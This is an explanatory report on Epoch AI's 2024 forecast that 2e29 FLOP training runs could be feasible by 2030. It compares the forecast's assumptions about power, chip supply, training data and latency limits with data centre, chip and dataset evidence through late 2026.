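# Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" and its record so far

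## What did the report ask, and how did it reach its answer?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. OpenAI probably used about 2e25 FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one such model. At the largest developers, it typically uses thousands of specialized chips for about three months.

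In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI, which published the report, is a nonprofit research group that grew out of an effort to catalog AI models and the resources behind them. Sevilla, its director, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that philanthropy and paid commissions fund its public work and that it takes no position on AI policy. Its clients have included Google, the UK government and the Electric Power Research Institute, so some organizations with a stake in the answer have paid for its research. Besiroglu has since left to help found Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for automating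 work.

Forecasters care about compute because it has been one of the best available predictors of a model's performance, as Sevilla explained in Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). An earlier analysis by Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to greater scale. Epoch AI was more guarded in the 2030 report, writing that scale probably accounted for most of the gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but that its share was less clear once later refinements were included. The link between scale and performance looks weaker now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning compute into capability, has dominated recent gains,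 though he still ranked compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The projections below concern the size of training runs, so they are only a loose guide to capability.

Most of the fourfold annual growth came from spending. Sevilla told Filan that the computing power a dollar buys had risen by only about 35% a year. The remaining increase, roughly threefold a year, came mainly from larger budgets and to a lesser extent from longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic. Buying many more chips each year requires factories to make them and power stations to run them, so physical limits are a natural place to look for the trend's end.

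### The 2e29 figure

The projection starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta published the training compute, which OpenAI never did for GPT-4. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pretraining took 3.8e25 FLOP. A standard rule of thumb confirms this. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text (about three quarters of a word), and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8e25. Epoch AI then applied six years of growth at 4.1-fold a year:

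3.8e25 FLOP × 4.1⁶ ≈ 1.8e29 FLOP, or about 2e29

Starting from the largest training runs of the time, at around 5e25 FLOP, and multiplying by exactly four each year also gives about 2e29 FLOP by 2030. In both calculations, 2e29 is the size that runs would reach if the trend continued. The report then tests whether the available supplies could support a run that large.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, with about 2e21 FLOP. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much, and a 2e29 FLOP run would use 10,000 times as much again. On this basis, Epoch AI suggested that by the end of the decade AI might advance as drastically as it had from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem-solving.

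The result is sensitive to the growth rate because growth compounds over six years. Epoch AI had estimated the 4.1 figure from notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The low and high ends of that interval would put the 2030 run at about 1e29 and 3.6e29 FLOP. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, the analysts found growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018 after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including those systems lowers the rate to 3.3, which would give about 5e28 FLOP in 2030.

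Earlier models give some support to the estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, that rate gives 1e25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra appeared. Epoch AI estimated 2e25 for GPT-4 and 5e25 for Gemini Ultra. However, both models were part of the data used to calculate the growth rate, and Sevilla told Filan that the Gemini figure could be off by a factor of five. An analyst with only the data from before GPT-3 would have estimated growth of anywhere from about 3 to 7 times a year.

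### Modeling the limits

Epoch AI modeled four possible constraints separately: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the communication delays that it called the latency wall. Each model converts a projected supply into the largest run that the supply would allow. For chips, the conversion is a multiplication:

run size = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilization × duration

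Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. The report counts chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, which performs about 2e15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen million H100s at 40% utilization for six months would complete 2e29 FLOP. The power model uses the same calculation, with watts instead of chips and operations per second per watt instead of chip speed. The data model estimates the largest run that the world's stock of text, images and video could support. The latency model estimates the largest run that could finish in time, given that its steps must happen one after another.

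Few of the inputs are known precisely, so the team estimated a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile for each, drawing on published evidence and, by its own account, on guesses and intuitions. It fitted a flexible probability curve to each input's three percentiles, then repeatedly drew random values from the curves. Each set of draws produced one possible maximum run size. The spread of the results gave an 80% interval for each limit, a range that the team thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

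Epoch AI correlated some of the draws. Heavy investment in chips would probably come with heavy investment in power, for example, so it gave the two growth rates a correlation of 0.5. It also set a correlation of +0.5 between run length and the growth of power supply, and another between run length and chip production, reasoning that developers short of either would train for longer. This is puzzling, because that reasoning implies a negative correlation. The positive sign makes long runs coincide with plentiful supply, which would tend to widen the intervals for both power and chips.

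| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (80% interval, FLOP) | Relative to 2e29 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency wall | 3e30 to 1e32 | 15 to 500 times |

A training run has to stay within all four limits at once, so the tightest one determines how large it can be. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. It considered the data limit the most uncertain and expected latency to constrain only much larger runs.

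Epoch AI called training runs of 2e29 FLOP "likely" feasible in one sentence of its introduction and "very likely" possible in the next. The power interval supports less confidence than either phrase suggests. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is exactly 2e29, so if the underlying distribution is roughly symmetric on that scale, there would be too little power for such a run about half the time. The intervals for chips and data also extend below 2e29. "Very likely" makes sense only if the supply estimates were deliberately conservative, as the team described them.

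### Run length and the largest developer's share

Two assumptions enter both the power and the chip estimates, and both multiply straight through to the result.

The first is that runs will last between two and nine months. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and GPT-4 took around 100 by outside estimates. Epoch AI had found that run length among notable models grew 1.2-fold a year after 2010, which compounds to threefold over six years. The report sets an upper bound because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who begins a very long run may lose to a rival who starts later, with better tools, and finishes sooner. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla compared this to a project to sequence human DNA that a later, faster effort overtook. Subsequent work by Epoch AI supports the bound, finding that runs longer than about nine months would be inefficient and that the trend would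 reach that length around 2027.

The length of the training run matters because the same hardware completes 4.5 times as many operations in nine months as in two. Epoch AI calculated that a single 5-gigawatt campus could complete about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days. It would need more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP, slightly longer than the nine-month maximum.

The other assumption concerns concentration. No developer can use all the world's AI chips, since competitors own many of them and some must serve existing models to customers. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied developer could put about 26% of the total into one run, with a range of 16 to 40%. (Its introduction gives 10 to 40%, but the detailed derivation supports the narrower range.)

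That derivation begins with chip holdings at the start of 2024. Meta and Microsoft each had an estimated 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. Google, which designs its own chips, had between 400,000 and 1.4 million, the highest estimate for any company. The worldwide total available for training was between 1.5 and 3.5 million, which put Google's share at about 33%, with a range of 20 to 50%.

Epoch AI then subtracted the chips that serve existing models, relying on a theoretical argument that developers should use about as much compute to run models as to train them. Suppose that in 2029 a developer uses one unit of compute for training and another to run the resulting models. If training grows fourfold, the 2030 run takes four units while the 2029 models still need one, so training gets 80% of the total. (The text of the appendix gives the split as three quarters to one quarter, which would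 make it 75%.) Multiplying 33% by 80% gives 26%.

This second step had weaker support than the first. Sevilla told Filan that he wanted more evidence that companies divide their compute this way before relying heavily on the argument, and he doubted that Meta divided its compute like this.

Later data support the ownership figure better than the allocation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, well within the original range. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of the company's total. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute for all purposes.

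Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimated that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80% assumption, because they are shares of a year's spending, while the assumption is about the share of a company's chips in use during a run. A company that devoted 80% of its chips to a run for two months would use about 13% of its annual computing time. OpenAI's 10% is lower than that, even though it covers several models and leaves the cost of serving customers out of the total, both of which raise the share.

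This evidence suggests that the 26% figure better describes what a determined developer could do than what developers ordinarily do. A company might still be able to concentrate its chips if it chose to. Under the 80% assumption, Google still owns enough to put roughly 20% of world supply into one run. If the true share were 10%, the power and chip limits would both fall by a factor of 2.6. The share may also rise, since Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

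### Feasible runs and actual runs

Epoch AI assessed what would be technically feasible and explicitly left out whether developers would be willing to pay for it. It estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost around $200 billion if the run lasted three months, or about half that if it lasted six. It considered spending on that scale "at least plausible", given what automating a large part of the economy might be worth, but did not forecast it. If no developer attempted such a run by 2030, the report's central claim could still be correct, provided the necessary power, chips and data were available.

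The estimates also left out several possible sources of extra supply. Epoch AI expected synthetic data, which AI models generate, to help with any shortage of human-made training data, but excluded it because the evidence was mixed. It considered only power in the United States and assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, even though it thought developers could afford new power plants. Its main chip projection left out the possibility that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would devote all its leading production lines to AI chips. These choices lower the estimated ceiling, but the assumption that one developer can use a quarter of the world's AI chips for a single training run raises it.

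## Have power and chip supply grown as the report expected?

Power and chip supply have both grown at least as fast as Epoch AI projected in 2024. The United States may already have about as much power capacity for AI as the report expected by 2030, and chip sales are growing slightly faster than the middle of the projected range. Power is still the less certain of the two, because equipment that takes five years to arrive could delay the sites developers need at the end of the decade.

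### The power estimate

Epoch AI scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Its share of servers, networking and cooling brings the total to about 1,700 watts, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 megawatts (MW)

of power capacity, the most electricity a site can draw at once. A 2e29 FLOP run is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to limit the rise in power. Chips would perform four times as many operations per watt by 2030 if efficiency kept improving by 28% a year. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again. Runs would also last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

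27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW)

That is only about 0.5% of US generating capacity, but supplying that much power to one site is difficult. Even aluminum smelters, which are among the largest users of power, rarely need much more than 1 GW.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power available to a single campus on companies' plans and industry opinion. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centers. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, thought suitable sites for 1 GW existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a campus of up to 5 GW. Epoch AI concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, enough for training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

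The top of that range depends on very long runs, since a 5 GW campus needs more than 300 days even for 2e29 FLOP. Yet Epoch AI wrote in its discussion of chips that runs would probably not exceed six months if hardware and algorithms kept improving at their current pace. A 5 GW campus would complete about 1.3e29 FLOP in six months. The 6 GW calculation also assumes a run longer than six months, though only slightly, because it triples Llama's 72 days to about seven months. A six-month run would need nearly 7 GW, and a 100-day run about 12 GW.

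A developer could draw on more power by spreading a training run over several campuses. US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, of which AI accounted for 3 GW. Epoch AI projected that the total would grow 15% a year to 90 GW by 2030, and that other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. At the assumed 26% share, the best-supplied developer could put about 8 GW into one run, which over six months is enough for almost exactly 2e29 FLOP. A run of plausible length could therefore reach the central estimate, provided that developers can train one model across several sites.

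The 30 GW figure is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. If total capacity grew 10% a year, about 10 GW would be left for AI, compared with about 60 GW at 20%. This helps explain why Epoch AI gave such a wide range, 2 to 45 GW, for the power available to one developer.

### Capacity in late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks the largest AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table below gives its November 2026 estimates for the five largest by power. The last column applies the 2024 report's formula, with 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, to a 100-day run on all of a site's chips.

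| Site | Power for computing hardware (MW) | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.0e28 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 5.7e27 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 7.0e27 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 5.3e27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 5.3e27 |

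These power figures leave out cooling, which the 2024 campus estimates included. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the usual adjustment is to add 20% for companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% for others. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.7 GW, New Carlisle at about 1.2 GW, and Abilene close to or just above 1 GW. Each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

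The largest campuses are already in the range the report gave for 2030. Colossus 2 could complete about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly ten times what the fourfold trend implies for the end of 2026. That figure is the site's capacity, and a single training run may use less because a site can divide its chips among many jobs and customers.

The 5 GW end of the range is still far off. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but known construction plans are slower. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW for computing in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Reaching 5 GW by the end of 2030 would then take nearly another doubling. Epoch AI also expects a pause in the growth of computing power at the largest site. It found no project likely to substantially exceed Colossus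 2 before the second half of 2027, though it expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Chip efficiency is roughly on track. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) for each H100-equivalent, down from 1.7 kW for an actual H100. OpenAI's whole fleet needed about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 6 GW calculation requires about 0.4 kW by 2030, so efficiency would have to improve by close to 30% a year for four more years.

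US power capacity for AI has grown faster than the report projected. The report's projected rise from 3 GW to 30 GW in six years, or 47% a year, would have brought capacity to about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by then would need about 30 GW, including power for other equipment and cooling, based on the chips' rated power. The US share is uncertain. A 2025 Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States, while other work by the group assumes 50%. At those shares, the US chips would need 15 to 22 GW. Some of them may not have been running yet, and the original 3 GW left out cooling, but capacity would still be above the projection after correcting for both.

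By late November 2026, the 99 sites in the database had a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. In September, when it covered 86 sites, the database accounted for an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Scaling up from that share gives about 46 GW worldwide and 23 to 35 GW in the United States. This calculation is crude, partly because compute and power are distributed differently, but it suggests the United States has roughly reached the 30 GW the report expected for 2030.

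Forecasts have risen too. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (the US power industry's research body) produced with Epoch AI, found that more than 50 GW of US capacity for AI was plausible by 2030. Epoch AI's summary, *How much power will frontier AI training demand in 2030?*, projected that the largest individual training runs would need 4 to 16 GW by then. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is near the bottom of that range, partly because the newer study expected run lengths to grow more slowly. The newer study put current US capacity at 5 GW, which now looks too low, and projected demand without testing whether suppliers could meet it.

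Forecasts of electricity use by all US data centers have generally risen too. One of the forecasts behind the 2024 report was 400 terawatt-hours in 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) now gives a range of 380 to 790, which would be 9% to 17% of US electricity, up from 4% to 5% today. EPRI expects natural gas to provide most of the additional supply.

### Could power still stop growth?

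Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the UK government, argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that power supply could fall short of AI's needs. Horton points out that buyers now commonly wait more than five years for large gas turbines. High-voltage transformers, which both the public grid and large private networks depend on, have also been taking five years or more. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that developers had planned 12 GW of data center campuses for the year but had started building only a third of that. Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because they remember the early 2000s, when demand for new power equipment collapsed after a construction boom and the transformer maker ABB had to close factories. Data centers also face political resistance, and New York State has placed a moratorium on new ones.

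On-site gas plants let developers avoid the wait for a grid connection, but the plants can also be delayed. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, expects the site to miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Morales (2026) reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency found power supply barely keeping up with data center growth worldwide.

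Developers can pay well above the normal price for workarounds that supply power quickly, because power costs much less than the chips that use it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. The H100s that a kilowatt could run cost about $17,000. Paying for new gas plants and their fuel would have added around 20% to a developer's hardware bill, rising to 40% by 2030 as computing power became cheaper. SpaceXAI paid extra for fast power at its Memphis data centers, where it used dozens of portable gas turbines, and advertised that it had built the first center in 122 days. In late 2025, Epoch AI's researchers argued in an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

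The workarounds seem to have worked so far. Individual projects have been delayed, but total capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Past growth is weaker evidence about 2030, though, because a transformer ordered today with a five-year wait would arrive at the end of 2031. New capacity before then has to come from orders already placed or from equipment with shorter waits. Horton also shows how quickly the problem would grow. If US capacity for AI rose tenfold between 2025 and 2030 and tenfold again by 2035, it would reach 500 GW.

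One developer would need about 6 to 12 GW for a 2e29 FLOP training run, depending on the run's length. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and had roughly tripled its capacity in each of the two previous years. Epoch AI expects the US Stargate sites alone to exceed 9 GW by 2029. But OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, so it would probably need well over 9 GW to attempt such a run without interrupting its products. Power shortages are likely to delay some campuses and could push a 2e29 run past 2030, but the evidence does not suggest that scaling will stop before then.

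### The chip estimate

Epoch AI projected chip supply by multiplying two growth rates. It expected production of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and chips to become 44% faster each year. The total computing power of the chips made each year would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.9 (1.3 × 1.44) to 2.9 (2 × 1.44) annually.

Epoch AI thought that two later stages in making an AI chip limited how fast die production could grow. One is advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor dies to memory using a process called CoWoS. The other is supplying high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The supply of silicon wafers, from which TSMC cuts the dies, was a smaller concern because the 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would use only about 5% of the capacity of one generation of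 TSMC's production lines.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is slightly above the middle of the range projected in the 2024 report, which also measured growth in the computing power of newly supplied chips. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock has grown at a similar rate, increasing 2.6-fold over a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

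Even if chip supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, training runs can keep growing fourfold a year until the largest run uses a substantial share of world supply. The share was small to begin with, as Llama 3.1's 16,000 H100s were about 1% of the number that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024.

Epoch AI did not expect them to reach that point by 2030. In its median projection, a single developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a 9e29 FLOP run, whereas a 2e29 FLOP run needs fewer than 20 million. The projection assumes that the developer has 26% of the world's supply, which implies a total of nearly 400 million. Separately, the report gives 100 million as the worldwide total needed for a 2e29 FLOP run if one developer has 20% of it.

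Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in late 2027 and 400 million in early 2029, ignoring chips that wear out or become obsolete. Even at 1.9-fold growth, the bottom of the projected range, it would pass 100 million in 2028.

TSMC's packaging capacity grew faster than the company had planned. TSMC aimed to reach 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2024 and to grow capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 35,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, so capacity grew by almost 90% in 2025.

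As packaging became easier to obtain, memory became the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. All three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

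Silicon wafers could be the next constraint. The four companies used only about 12% of the most advanced wafers in 2025, while the 2024 report assumed that AI chips would take around 20%. The companies could still get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but Nvidia's next chips will move to TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, where AI companies will compete for a larger share of the output.

### Pooling the country's chips

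One developer can use only a quarter of the chip supply. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that if the US government combined private companies' AI chips in a single project, it could complete a 2e29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027. The project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, and its annual spending as a share of the economy would be comparable to the Apollo program's at its peak.

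Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of new gas plants that US companies planned to open in 2027. That is about 0.27 kW for each H100-equivalent, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 needs. They seem to have reduced the power in proportion to the chips' 40% utilization, but a chip performing 60% fewer operations than its peak does not use 60% less electricity. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would need more than 30 GW. More efficient chips would lower that figure by the end of 2027, but the project would probably still have to spread its run across existing data centers instead of concentrating it at one site, as they assumed.

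Their estimate of the benefit from pooling does not depend on this calculation. They found that combining the chips, without any increase in spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and let training runs reach a given size about a year sooner. The gain is modest because training compute has historically grown fourfold a year. Chip supply grows more slowly, so a developer without pooled chips would need about a year and a half to get the same fourfold increase from growing supply.

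The same reasoning applies if the 26% share is too high. A developer that could devote only 10% of the world's chips to a run would need a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents to reach 2e29 FLOP. At the current growth rate, cumulative sales would reach that level in 2028.

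## Have data or communication delays become limits?

Data shortages and communication delays do not appear to have stopped training runs from growing, but both could matter before runs reach 2e29 FLOP. Many developers now train models that need far more data for the same compute than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, so human-written text alone probably cannot support a run that large. The latency wall, where communication delays would limit the size of a run, is further off, although chips may start to lose efficiency in much smaller runs.

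### The stock of data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. That was more than 30 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. To convert tokens into compute, it applied the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

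6 × 25e12 parameters × 500e12 tokens = 7.5e28 FLOP

Parameters and tokens grow in proportion under this rule, so compute grows with the square of the data. A 2e29 FLOP run would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected the web's text to grow by 50% by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which would be nearly enough. Developers discard much of the web as low-quality, but they can train on the better text several times. Epoch AI put each effect at a factor of five, so they cancel out.

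Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens to this supply. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second of video as 22 text tokens. The added data would raise the largest possible run to about 2.5e29 FLOP, even if the web didn't grow. Epoch AI wrote that images and video would allow runs ten times larger than text alone would. But a run that large would need about three times as much data, and these figures slightly less than double the supply.

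The figure of 22 tokens came from an especially compact way of encoding images, and Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. At 2 tokens, images and video would add less than a tenth to the stock of text, and the limit would be about 9e28 FLOP. At 290, they would add more than ten times the stock of text, and the limit would exceed 1e31. It was also unclear how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning. Given these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated the usable data at about 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. The compute limit grows with the square of the data, so this fiftyfold range became 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, making data the most uncertain of the four limits.

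The calculation also assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models now use a sparse design called mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. This saves compute, but the model may still need data in proportion to its full size. Epoch AI noted that sparse models could therefore exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less. It set the problem aside because researchers understood little about how such models scale.

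According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token. That is about 20 training tokens per parameter, as in the Chinchilla rule, but more than 670 per active parameter. At the same ratios, the web's estimated 500 trillion tokens of text would support a run of only about 2e27 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run would need about 4,700 trillion tokens, or nine times as many.

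Developers could respond to a shortage of data by making their models less sparse or by training larger models on the same data. Epoch AI calculated that a developer could go up to 3,000 times beyond the Chinchilla balance before the benefit of further training fell to about a tenth of its usual level. A shortage would therefore make very large runs less worthwhile, but not impossible.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year and that the largest runs could use up public human-written text before 2030. At that rate, datasets would grow from the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 500 trillion around the start of 2028.

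The datasets that developers have disclosed since then are well behind that pace. Two years after Llama, V4-Pro's dataset is only about twice as large, while the trend would give more than 110 trillion tokens. Three Korean models used less data: the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 19.7 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion. The leading American developers do not publish their totals, and their datasets may be much larger.

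### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI argued that synthetic data could help train models because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer can keep only those that pass a set of tests. These are better than the model's typical output, so they can help train a stronger model.

Epoch AI estimated that generating such data would take about as much compute as training on it. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it would take 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. The existing model uses 2N FLOP to generate a token. Epoch AI estimated that having it reason step by step would multiply that by ten, to 20N FLOP, and raise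 its answers to the quality expected of the new model. A 2e29 FLOP training run using only synthetic data would therefore take about 4e29 FLOP including data generation, which would put more pressure on power and chip supply.

There were reasons to doubt this technique. Models that train repeatedly on other models' output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. Imperfect checks also let errors through, however many answers a model produces. In 2024, Epoch AI had not yet seen anyone use the technique successfully at scale to pretrain a leading model.

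Developers have since pretrained models on trillions of synthetic tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Upstage generated 4.5 trillion for Solar Open, and synthetic data made up as much as 64% of the mix in the later phases of training. This shows that developers can produce synthetic data in bulk, but it is weaker evidence that such data can replace human writing. About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens were web text rephrased, so they restate existing information. DatologyAI's full set is also only about one six-hundredth of what a 2e29 FLOP run would need at V4-Pro's ratios. DeepSeek still considers model collapse a risk, and it filters automatically generated pages out of its web data.

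The argument about checking answers has held up better in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's R1 model turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions into trillions of tokens of training data. This lets developers use more compute without finding much more human text. The method works most clearly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI was less sure how far the gains would extend to other subjects, partly because a model may struggle to generate examples of abilities it has not begun to learn.

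Training compute could therefore keep growing even if human-written text runs out. A 2e29 FLOP run would probably depend on some combination of video, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that these remain useful at that scale.

### The latency wall

Training has to happen partly in sequence. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. The developer also divides the data into batches and updates the parameters after each batch, before the next can begin. More chips cannot remove these waits, so there is a minimum time for any run:

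run time ≥ delay per layer × layers × (tokens ÷ batch size)

Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more tokens to a batch does little to improve each update.

Epoch AI first considered delays within a single server. Starting a matrix multiplication on a chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from several chips takes about 9 more. Each layer involves four such multiplications, and each batch passes through it twice, forward and backward. The total delay is about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 was rumored to have used.

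With those figures, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. If it were scaled the way earlier researchers scaled their models, it would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least 0.11 seconds. The Chinchilla rule calls for 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. Training on them would take roughly nine months and use 6e31 FLOP.

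Delays between servers lower the limit on the size of a training run. Epoch AI considered a cluster of 300 million H100s in which 16 groups of chips had to combine their results after every multiplication. In that cluster, the delay rises to about 50 microseconds per multiplication and 400 microseconds per layer, and the largest possible run falls to about 7e30 FLOP, which is still 35 times 2e29 FLOP.

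Batch sizes have since grown past the report's assumption. V4-Pro's batches reached 94.4 million tokens. That increase alone would roughly double the largest possible training run in the nine-month example.

### Moving data between chips

A run can become inefficient long before it reaches the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled how quickly chips could fetch data from their own memory and exchange it with each other. They found that chips in a three-month run on H100s would fall below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain if the run used more than about 2e28 FLOP, or 7e28 FLOP for sparse models.

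Communication delays can become a problem in larger clusters because they have to cut the work into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices of side d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four. If the pieces become small enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

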